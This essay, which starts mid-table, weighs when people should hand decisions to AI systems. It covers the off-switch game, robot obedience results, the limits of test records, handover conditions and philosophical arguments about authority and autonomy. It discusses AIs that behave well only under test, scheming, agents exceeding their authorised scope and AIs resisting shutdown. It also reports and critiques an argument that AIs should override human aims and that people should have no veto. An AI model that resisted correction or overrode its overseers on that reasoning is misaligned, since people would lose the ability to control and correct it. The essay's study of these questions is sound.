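| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks and she can't see which code it has, her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. They do better when the AI sometimes acts without asking, even though it shares her aims and she makes no mistakes.

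The AI could solve this by telling her which code it has. She could then approve only matching code, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But in some versions of the game, giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes it best for the AI to defer less often. Complete communication is least likely with very capable AIs, for which the off switch matters most, because they may know far more than they could explain in the time available.

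### Obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from its owner. The robot can carry out every order, or it can estimate her preferences from her past orders and do whatever suits them best, even if she has just ordered something else.

Milli and colleagues prove that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by occasionally disobeying than by always obeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

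The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. For example, if a car's designers account for its owner's desire for speed and low cost but overlook her fear of bridges, the car will treat her orders to avoid a bridge as mistakes. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out preferences disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant preferences obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than those that always obeyed.

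Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether they fit its model. If they don't, the robot treats the model as incomplete and keeps obeying. The safeguard improved results when the model lacked information and did no harm otherwise. They conclude that robots should eventually use judgement about orders, but that designers should make them err towards obedience for now.

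That seems right for human control more generally. The case for letting a machine overrule people depends on the machine being right about what they want more often than they are. If people can't establish that, they can't tell whether a confident machine is right, and only the off switch protects them if it is wrong.

### What a clean record proves

People usually judge a system by its record. Suppose that it has completed n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of roughly:

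p = 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to show it. If each failure costs $1 million, a 0.3% failure rate means an average loss of $3,000 per decision. For the clerk whose program could lose $1 million in a single wrong payment, a $1 check was worthwhile unless faults were rarer than one in 800,000. To show from the record alone that faults were that rare, she would need about 2.4 million payments without an error.

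This limit also assumes that future cases resemble the trials. If 1% of future cases are of a kind not included in the trials, and the system fails on half of those, its overall failure rate will be at least 0.5%, which is above the limit. A thousand drives in sunshine give little information about how a self-driving car will perform in snow. Trials that closely resemble one another provide less evidence than the same number of varied trials, and when a developer updates the system, some of the old record may no longer apply.

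Test results can't show how a system will behave in use if it behaves differently when tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI behaves well only when it detects a test. If such an AI and a sound one would both pass all 1,000 tests, the chance is still 10% after the AI passes them, and more tests of the same sort won't reduce it.

In their advice on deferring to AI systems, Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research want developers to rule out several problems before relying on behavioural tests: deliberate deception, tampering with training data, attacks that take over an AI after testing, and behaviour that changes simply because a test is obvious. Even then, the tests would have to show that good behaviour carries over to work that nobody can check. Testers also can't safely give an AI real power over a company or a country to see how it behaves, so the handover itself would be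 its first trial under those conditions.

In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to those systems, because it requires a record with no failures. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a failure rate from the reports either, because they don't know how many times the agents stayed within their limits.

### The timing of large handovers

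If Kokotajlo is right that people will hand off trust too early and decisions too late, there will be an awkward period in between. For example, a company might let AI systems run its data centres and improve themselves while managers still have to approve every plan for reducing the risks. The systems could then harm the company if they turned against it, but the company wouldn't get the full benefit of their judgement.

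He says a government might knowingly take that risk if it were in an arms race so dangerous that leaving the decisions to people seemed worse. Two rival countries might also trust AI systems to enforce a treaty that neither trusted the other's leaders to keep. In some cases there may be no way to hand over decisions without handing over trust as well.

His forecast is a judgement about how leaders will behave, and no data from comparable cases support it. Kokotajlo also concedes that such a period might make sense, because an honest and obedient AI may still have different values. Under the theory, such an AI would be aligned enough for many particular decisions but not for all.

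Greenblatt and Stastny ask what would have to be true before people deferred to AI systems on almost everything to do with managing AI risk, including safety research, strategy and the development of successor systems. They set demanding conditions:

- The AIs must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They must do good work even on messy, open-ended tasks that people can't check.
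- They need sound judgement in areas where they get little feedback.
- They have to stay that way through the equivalent of decades of human work.
- They must remain under the authority of some group of people, who would still decide long-term questions such as how the world should be governed.

Greenblatt and Stastny advise deferring to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed, roughly that of top human experts, rather than waiting for the most capable ones. More capable systems are harder to oversee, they argue, and may be more likely to scheme. They expect that even AIs near the minimum might work more than 30 times as fast as people, so there would be little need for smarter ones to save time. They also worry that developers will keep making AI more powerful while putting off preparations for a handover. Kokotajlo has a similar worry about handing over decisions too late.

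The first AIs would not have to be perfect if they could make their successors more trustworthy. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that this is possible, but unsure how good the first AIs would have to be. They guess that AIs that were good enough would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rival projects and other dangers. The guess does not cover the hardest part, which is making the first AIs good enough and knowing that they are.

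Deferring on almost everything is close to the universal delegation that requires total trust and near-perfect alignment. Greenblatt and Stastny can accept less because they ask only whether deferring has better expected results than the alternatives. They say a rushed handover would pose huge risks and more time would be much better, but handing over may still be the best choice if no more time is available. This reasoning is sound, but it makes the decision depend heavily on how bad the alternatives are. A company that wants to hand over early has an incentive to exaggerate the danger from its rivals, so someone outside the company should check its estimate of that danger.

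### Keeping a way back

A handover that people can reverse is easier to justify. Suppose that there is a 90% chance that an AI is good, in which case handing over is worth +10, and a 10% chance that it is bad, in which case handing over costs 100:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

People should refuse. Now suppose that they have a 50% chance of noticing a bad AI and taking back control in time to limit the loss to 10. The average loss from a bad AI falls from 100 to 55:

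0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 55 = 3.5

With these numbers, even a 12% chance of recovering in time would make the handover worthwhile. This is a reason to start with decisions that people can undo.

However, people are likely to overestimate their chance of recovering. They would have to notice the problem, and they tend to stop checking systems that usually work. They would also have to be able to do the work themselves. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals gets practice in judging them, but little in coming up with options or carrying out a decision under pressure. Its members could lose the ability to do without the AI and still sound competent for years, and nothing would reveal the loss while the AI performed well. A government that wants to be able to take decisions back should therefore have its officials make some of them from start to finish while the AI is still working well.

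Handing trust to AI on a large scale may also be hard to reverse, because an AI powerful enough to do serious harm could be powerful enough to stop people taking back control. Greenblatt and Stastny don't regard recovering from a handover to scheming AIs as a promising hope, though they think it would be somewhat more likely with less capable ones. An honest AI could also resist if it followed the reasoning of the off-switch game, because it would conclude that it should not let people take back control if it thought they were more likely than it was to be wrong about doing so. People can rely on being able to take back control only if the AI accepts being switched off even when it is sure they are making a mistake.

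## If an AI were perfect, would there still be reasons to keep control?

No record of past successes could prove that an AI is accurate and aligned, but suppose its user knows this for certain. If only expected results matter, she should let it decide everything. Any reason she still has to keep control must concern something other than how well the decisions turn out.

### When an authority is worth obeying

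In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

A woman with diabetes has good reason to keep her blood sugar steady. If she keeps it steadier by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by working out her own, the doctor has authority over her on that subject. The prescription is meant to replace her own calculation. If she still did the calculation and followed the prescription only when the two matched, she would gain nothing from having a doctor. The same doctor has no authority over her choice of novels, and perhaps none over the insulin dose of a patient who is also a diabetes specialist.

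Raz adds a second condition, that even a very wise adviser has no authority over people on matters where deciding for themselves is more important than deciding well. A perfect matchmaker might find the woman a better husband than she would find alone, but she could reasonably think it more important to choose for herself.

A perfect AI would meet the first condition on every subject. It would have authority over her insulin and her tax return, but not over her marriage if that is hers to decide. Raz's conditions don't specify which matters are a person's own to decide, and people would disagree about them. They might disagree about holidays, for example, because some people love planning them and others would rather not think about them.

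The philosophical anarchist Robert Wolff claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, since someone who does a thing because she was told to has stopped judging for herself whether it is right. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets this claim against Raz's account of authority. A follower of Raz can reply that a patient who obeys her doctor used her judgement when she recognised that the doctor knew more, and can use it again if the doctor starts to make mistakes. This reply works well for doctors but is weaker for an AI that people obey on everything, because after the first decision to defer they would have very little left to judge.

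Raz's thesis is also about the reasons a person has, which may differ from what she wants. A smoker who doesn't want to quit may still have good reason to. An AI that shared her aims would buy her cigarettes, while one that acted on her reasons might refuse. This difference is very important to one recent argument for handing over control.

### The argument for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He says that developers could make AIs kinder and more honest than evolution made people, and that AIs are likely to become far more intelligent. New technology may also require decisions faster than any person can make them.

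Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that reason about ethics and change their views when they meet good arguments, rather than simply carry out what people now want. Past societies tortured prisoners, fought needless wars and oppressed people for their race or religion, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. An AI that shared a plantation owner's aims would have helped him run the plantation. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that people today are badly wrong about the suffering of wild animals, and that they may later mistreat digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). Good advice from AIs might not be enough to stop them, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely give it up, so he wants AIs to act on their ethical conclusions too. These AIs would sometimes override people's aims, so they would not be aligned in the sense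 of sharing those aims.

He compares three possible futures. In the first and best, AIs use the resources of space according to the correct values. In the second, they follow a compromise between reasonable moral views. In the third, which he expects if people keep control, nobody guides the future by any particular moral view. He guesses that the second future would have less than 10% of the value of the first, and the third less than 10% of the value of the second, so the future under human control would have less than 1% of the value of the best one.

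Much of the argument's urgency comes from these guesses, which are based on the assumption that value keeps growing as more of the universe fills with happy beings. Someone might instead think that a few billion people living well for a long time would already achieve most of what matters. That person would reject the figures and see much less reason to hurry.

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over yet. Before leaving most critical decisions to AIs, he wants them to pass six tests:

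- There is strong evidence that they have no hidden motives, either from good behaviour when they could have got away with bad, or from research that reveals their motives directly.
- They are better at philosophy than the best humans, and sometimes reach conclusions that people don't hold.
- They remain willing to change their values and don't try to fix their current ones for ever.
- They have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he says current models lack.
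- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most of them.
- They have made good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and have then advised people on high-stakes ones for some time.

The philosophy test looks the hardest to carry out. He suggests surveying professional philosophers, but they disagree about the questions he wants the AIs to settle. They could judge whether an argument was clever and careful, but they have no independent way to check its conclusion. They might be no more impressed by an AI that reached a surprising true conclusion than by one that reached a surprising false one.

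One objection to giving a perfect AI control is that most people would lose their say over important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that few people object that children can't vote. Nobody thinks, he adds, that a public that knows nothing about cancer must vote on which treatments to develop. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to better decisions. He also argues that people could keep full control of the solar system while AIs direct the use of everything beyond it, which most people care little about.

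His boldest reply is that human control would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. If digital minds are possible, they could eventually vastly outnumber people. Giving them ordinary political rights would then let them make nearly all decisions democratically. He estimates that billions of beings would benefit for every human who lost a say.

The reply about the solar system is the most persuasive, because people would have to give up little that they want. The comparison with children is weaker, since children grow up and get the vote. If digital minds could vote, anyone able to copy one could also create more voters, so a company that ran a billion copies of one mind might win an election without persuading anybody. Bentham's Bulldog does want strict rules on who may create powerful AIs, and those rules would have to be in place before the voting began.

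He also rejects a human veto. Magnus Carlsen would play worse chess if an amateur could veto his moves, and human reviewers can make a very accurate machine's decisions worse in the same way. But this comparison assumes that a veto is only meant to improve decisions. People may also want one as protection in case the machine fails, even if it never has.

### Power that nobody uses

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1970 that people might one day survive only as long as computers let them: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." A well-loved dog may roam the house freely, but only because its owner allows it.

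Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think this kind of dependence is itself a loss of freedom. On Philip Pettit's account, an agent dominates a person if it can interfere in her choices as it pleases, without having to respect her interests as she sees them. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one tomorrow. A democratic law interferes with people but need not dominate them, because they can challenge it and remove the government that passed it. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that by this standard even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people if they had no effective way to contest what it did.

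This objection would still apply if the AI left people to make all the decisions they cared about, because they would be making them only with its permission, like the dog choosing where to sleep.

A defender of the AI can reply that people know it will never want to interfere, so they would have no reason to flatter it or worry about its mood. Having to do so is much of what makes life under a human master degrading. The republican will answer that the AI could still interfere if it wanted to. But a neighbour could also attack someone with a kitchen knife, and a large enough crowd could overpower anyone. If every possible interference made people unfree, even when they were certain it would never happen, nobody would ever have been free.

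Republicans can answer that police and courts restrain the neighbour, while nothing outside the AI would restrain the AI. That difference is real, but if the AI is perfect, the only harm lies in the relationship itself, because the AI will do no harm and people have no cause to fear it. That harm may still matter, but it has to be weighed against the domination that people now suffer from violent husbands, bullying employers and corrupt officials, some of which a powerful AI could end.

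The objection also concerns how much power an AI has, not how often people follow its advice. A perfect route planner without access to the car's controls dominates nobody, even if every driver in the city follows its directions. In Kokotajlo's terms, republicans have reason to oppose a trust handoff, which puts AI systems in a position to do serious harm, but not necessarily a decision handoff. A society could take a perfect AI's advice on everything and remain free in Pettit's sense, as long as it could ignore the advice and switch the AI off.

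### Good decisions and the right to make them

A passenger who knows the way better than the driver still isn't entitled to grab the wheel. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing better gives someone the right to command, and Rost applies the idea to superintelligent AI.

Raz's thesis seems to include this step, since it gives authority to whoever helps people act on their reasons. A supporter might say that the passenger fails the second condition because drivers have good reason to steer for themselves. But that reply depends mostly on the second condition, which for a government would have to cover nearly everything that citizens want a say in.

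Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that anyone who exercises power over others has to justify what they use it for, how they use it and what entitles them to use it. Good results settle only the first question. The second calls for procedures like those of a fair legal system: treating like cases alike, explaining decisions, hearing challenges and removing those who persistently abuse their position. The third depends on whether the power comes from the people who live under it. Without such limits, Lazar argues, power threatens people's freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to shape their society together.

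Lazar's example is the phone apps that warned people they had been near someone with COVID-19. A central database of contacts would have helped health workers trace infections but would have reduced people's privacy somewhat. The apps could work properly only with Google's and Apple's technology, and the two companies chose a decentralised system that could not support manual tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar argues that the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made the decision.

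A perfect AI could do well on all three questions. It would use power for good ends, and it could treat people consistently, give reasons and hear appeals. Citizens could also elect it and vote every few years on whether to keep it. Lazar's argument therefore counts against an AI that a company or a general installs, but much less against one that the public has chosen and can dismiss. He also accepts that enough good might outweigh the objections without answering them. If an unelected AI could end malaria by taking charge of health policy, people might fairly object to its authority and still be right to let it go ahead.

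### Taking part and understanding

An appointed AI could still leave citizens with little part in public decisions. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise these decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in decisions and to understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder and so threatens legitimacy, even when the decisions improve.

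Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. The company stored goods wherever a shelf had space, while software recorded each location and planned the workers' routes. The workers knew that the system's purpose was efficiency, but they could not find anything without it. Danaher fears that something similar could happen in government. Taxpayers might know that a program picks out likely tax evaders without knowing which factors it uses. He thinks taxpayers should be able to examine and challenge those factors, because the state is using force against them.

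Danaher treats the loss of understanding as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of these systems, and he doesn't conclude that people should remove them. A program can find tax evaders that an understaffed office would miss, for example, and a carefully built one might be less prejudiced than officials.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) replies that obscure decision-making isn't wrong in itself. It makes a government illegitimate when it leads officials to violate the public's rights or neglect their own obligations, and algorithms do not seem to be bound by those obligations in the same way. This is a stronger defence of an AI that governs by itself than of one that officials use, because a tax office that uses software to fine people still owes them an explanation.

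Perhaps people could choose the aims of policy and let a perfect AI choose the means. For example, they would decide how much tax to raise and from whom, and the AI would work out how to collect it. Aims and means are hard to separate, because the most effective way to catch tax evaders might be to read everyone's messages, which people may object to. But an AI that shared people's aims would know how much they minded this, and could ask them when it was unsure.

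Participation would also have little point where a question had a right answer and everyone knew that the AI had it. Residents would not hold a long meeting about which flood barrier would withstand a storm, because they could ask the AI. This seems a small loss, since few people now insist on voting on engineering questions. Danaher's argument is stronger when a community is deciding what it wants, such as whether to protect a village from the sea or pay its residents to leave. People often work out their views on such questions by arguing with one another, so an AI that announced the answer in advance might prevent them from forming the aims it was supposed to share.

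### Answering to people who can't follow

Officials who answer to the public have to show what they did, defend it to someone who can judge the defence, and face consequences if the defence fails. Rost argues that all of this assumes "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

Legislators know less about money than the central bank they oversee, but with economists' help they can check whether it met its inflation target, question its governor and eventually replace her. If vague minutes weaken one of these checks, the other two still work. With a superintelligent AI, all three could fail at once, because each depends on overseers who can judge the AI's performance for themselves.

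Rost separates opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to see it or a company keeps it secret, and better tools or laws could fix that. It is incomprehensible if people could see every step and still not follow it. A 200-page court judgment is hard to read but not incomprehensible, because a patient reader can understand it. Rost expects that a superintelligence would often reason in ways that no reader could follow, because its advantage would come from reasoning that way.

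On Raz's account, people could get round this by judging the AI by its record. The woman with diabetes doesn't need to understand pharmacology to notice that she feels better. Rost thinks this would be difficult because the AI might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and because it could foresee and influence the measures people used to judge it.

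These are strong reasons to doubt that people could ever verify a superintelligent AI. But if we assume they have verified it, much of the objection disappears. Legislators question central bankers largely to uncover mistakes and self-interest, and a perfect AI would have neither. Rost is right that his argument holds even if the AI is aligned, but an aligned AI that nobody can check is very different from one that people have verified.

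There would still be some reason to keep control. Someone sent to prison is entitled to an explanation she can understand, even if the verdict is certainly correct. A perfect AI could give her a simplified but honest one, as doctors do for patients. That would probably be enough for a prison sentence, which depends on facts and rules that people can follow. It might not be enough for a plan to manage the world's climate over two centuries. Rost suggests that the AI might have to be kept out of areas where people can't assess the results, which would rule out some of the decisions that Bentham's Bulldog most wants to hand over.

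Rost also considers the objection that AI was bound to fail because he judged it by theories designed for human rulers. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that some of AI's failures may reveal gaps in the theories. He thinks political philosophy has no answer yet to the question of how anyone could contest the decisions of a far superior mind.

### Running one's own life

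Krook imagines an AI that always acts in people's best interests, and argues that they would still lose their autonomy, for which no reward could compensate. By autonomy he means people's capacity to determine the course of their own lives, including which desires they want to have. He compares the AI's rule to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of an adult's money and personal decisions, as happened to the singer Britney Spears for 13 years. He argues that if an AI could choose better than any of us, that could justify putting the whole human race under a conservatorship.

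In one of his examples, a self-driving car is instructed to do everything it can to prevent harm, so it refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a wet Sunday night. This would be infuriating, but the car isn't aligned with her, because she cares about the party as well as her safety and the car was built only to prevent harm. A perfect AI would weigh the small risk as she does and drive her there.

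Krook also recalls the American slave owners who defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This shows that the owners' claim was false, but not that a person who really was content, and had chosen to delegate her decisions and could take them back, would be in anything like a slave's position. The claim that no reward could compensate for lost autonomy is also too strong. Soldiers and monks willingly give up much of their autonomy, and in experiments people will pay to keep a decision, but only up to a limit.

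A more modest claim is harder to dismiss: some things are valuable only if people do them themselves. A father may give a better wedding speech if an AI writes it, but his daughter wants to hear from him. A woman who opens a restaurant and loses her savings may be glad years later that she tried, even though a perfect AI would have told her it would fail.

If a person values choosing for herself, an AI that shares her aims can take that into account. Suppose making her own choice is worth 5 points to her. If the AI would choose a holiday 3 points better for her than the one she would choose, it should leave the choice to her. If it would choose a surgeon 40 points better, it should make the choice. A perfect AI could therefore avoid most of the objection that people lose something when they don't choose for themselves, by deciding only where they would gain more than they lost.

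However, her choices would not be quite the same as before, because she would know she could get the best answer by asking. If she asked, making the decision would be a formality, and if she didn't, she would be choosing to know less than she could. Someone picking a career might find that this spoils the sense of having found her own way, or she might get used to it, as walkers do when they leave their phones in their rucksacks and enjoy getting lost. Her reaction is hard to predict, though an AI that made no errors about her could presumably do so.

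She might also want to decide which decisions are hers. An AI could let her, but then it would sometimes have to let her keep the choice of surgeon and choose badly. If it stepped in, it would be treating her as Krook's guardian treats a ward. Whether it should step in depends on whether it serves her aims or the reasons she has, and Raz and Bentham's Bulldog would both have it consider more than what she wants.

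### Whose aims would it share?

The problem gets worse when the AI serves more than one person. Suppose a driver and two passengers are deciding where to spend the day, and their perfect AI knows exactly what each of them wants.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Beach | Museum | Hills |
| First passenger | Museum | Hills | Beach |
| Second passenger | Hills | Beach | Museum |

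Two of the three people prefer the beach to the museum, two prefer the museum to the hills, and two prefer the hills to the beach. Wherever the AI takes them, a majority would rather be somewhere else. The AI is right about what each person wants, but the group as a whole has no consistent preference for it to follow.

An AI serving a group whose members disagree could ask how strongly each person feels, let them take turns, or draw lots. Any of these rules might be fair, but they may produce different decisions. The AI can be aligned with the group only after the group has agreed on a rule, and its members may disagree about that too.

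A perfect AI could still settle many disputes. If two voters both want fewer road deaths and disagree about speed cameras only because they disagree about whether the cameras work, an accurate answer would end their argument. It would not end an argument between voters who agree on how many lives the cameras save but disagree about whether that is worth the loss of privacy.

Moral disagreements can be much deeper than this. Bentham's Bulldog discusses two views about how to judge a population. Totalism adds up everyone's well-being. Critical-level theories count an extra happy life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some threshold, so that each life contributes:

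value of a life = its well-being − the critical level

The table compares two possible worlds, with invented numbers and a critical level of 5.

| | 10 billion people with well-being of 80 | 1 trillion people with well-being of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 800 billion | 2 trillion |
| Critical-level theory | 750 billion | −3 trillion |

A totalist thinks the second world is more than twice as good as the first, while a critical-level theorist thinks it is worse than having no people at all. If an AI created the best possible future by either one's standards, that future would be poor or disastrous by the other's.

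Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to find the correct answer and act on it, whatever people think. If there is no correct answer, he wants a compromise, as though each moral view had delegates in a parliament. In his example, people who had reflected ideally would be 50% totalists, 20% critical-level theorists and 30% supporters of person-affecting views, on which there is generally no moral reason to create extra happy people. The outcome would also depend on how the parliament made decisions. If one more delegate joined the totalists, they could win every majority vote. If the delegates bargained, the smaller groups could trade away what mattered little to them for what mattered most. The AI would need to know the parliament's rules, and what counts as ideal reflection, before it could make the correct compromise.

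Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, takes a similar approach. Anthropic hopes Claude will follow a true, universal ethics if one exists. If none does, Claude should follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into, and failing that, the document's own ideals as people committed to them would refine them. Somebody still has to judge which case applies. Lazar notes that developers who make a chatbot refuse certain requests describe this as aligning it with human values, but they are also governing its users.

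Even one person's aims can be hard to define. She may want adventure at 20 and wish at 60 that she had saved for a pension. An AI that advised her every day would also influence what she wants, and it could satisfy her more easily by encouraging her to want less. So "perfect" has a fairly clear meaning for a person with settled aims and a limited task, such as getting home by the fastest road. For a whole society, it has a fairly clear meaning only after people have agreed how to settle their differences, and even a perfectly accurate AI can't make that agreement for them.

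### One person's choice and everyone's

A person who delegates her own decisions has consented to it, bears most of the consequences and can stop. None of the objections gives much reason to prevent her from delegating, although a friend might worry if she delegated everything. When a society delegates its decisions, it also commits the people who voted against doing so.

The two are not always easy to separate. If everyone else lets an AI negotiate their salary, someone who insists on negotiating for herself may end up earning less. A person's mistakes may also hurt others. Krook notes that the safety record of Waymo's driverless cars leads some people to ask whether humans should stop driving. The value of making one's own mistakes is a weak reason to put pedestrians at risk. A city could ban human drivers from its streets and still leave private tracks open for people who love driving,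 but nobody can opt out of a tax system or a climate policy.

Raz's thesis works best for individuals, because its test is whether each person would do better by obeying. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. One reason to agree is that citizens may claim a share in making the law even when someone else would make it better.

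Suppose that 60% of voters choose to put a perfect AI in charge of the economy. The other 40% have lost a vote, as people do in every election, but a permanent handover would also take away their usual chance to campaign to reverse the result. They would have less to complain about under the arrangement Rost describes, in which the AI has authority over one specified area, local and national governments control everything else, humans can suspend the AI, and regular votes decide whether it continues.

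Rost doubts that such limits would last, even with an AI that respected them. Legislatures would see how well it did its job and give it others. In a crisis, people would want it to act beyond its mandate, and would approve afterwards because the action had worked. Problems in one area also affect others, so an AI in charge of the economy would soon have good reason to ask for a say in education. Each step might be voluntary and sensible, but after 50 years the vote on whether to continue could be a formality, because nobody else would know how to run the economy.

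In emergencies, ancient Rome sometimes gave one man, called a dictator, full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. According to Rost, such appointments succeeded partly because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. Such pressure wouldn't work on a far more capable AI, so whether it gave up power would depend on its own motives.

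An AI that shared the citizens' aims would give up power if they voted to take it back, even if it knew that they would govern worse. A morally reflective AI might see handing power back as a terrible mistake affecting billions of beings. Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to include a legal way for people to retake control, something like a constitutional convention. But he also argues that people should not be able to veto a wiser AI's decisions, and a right to take back all its power would be a broader veto than blocking any single decision.
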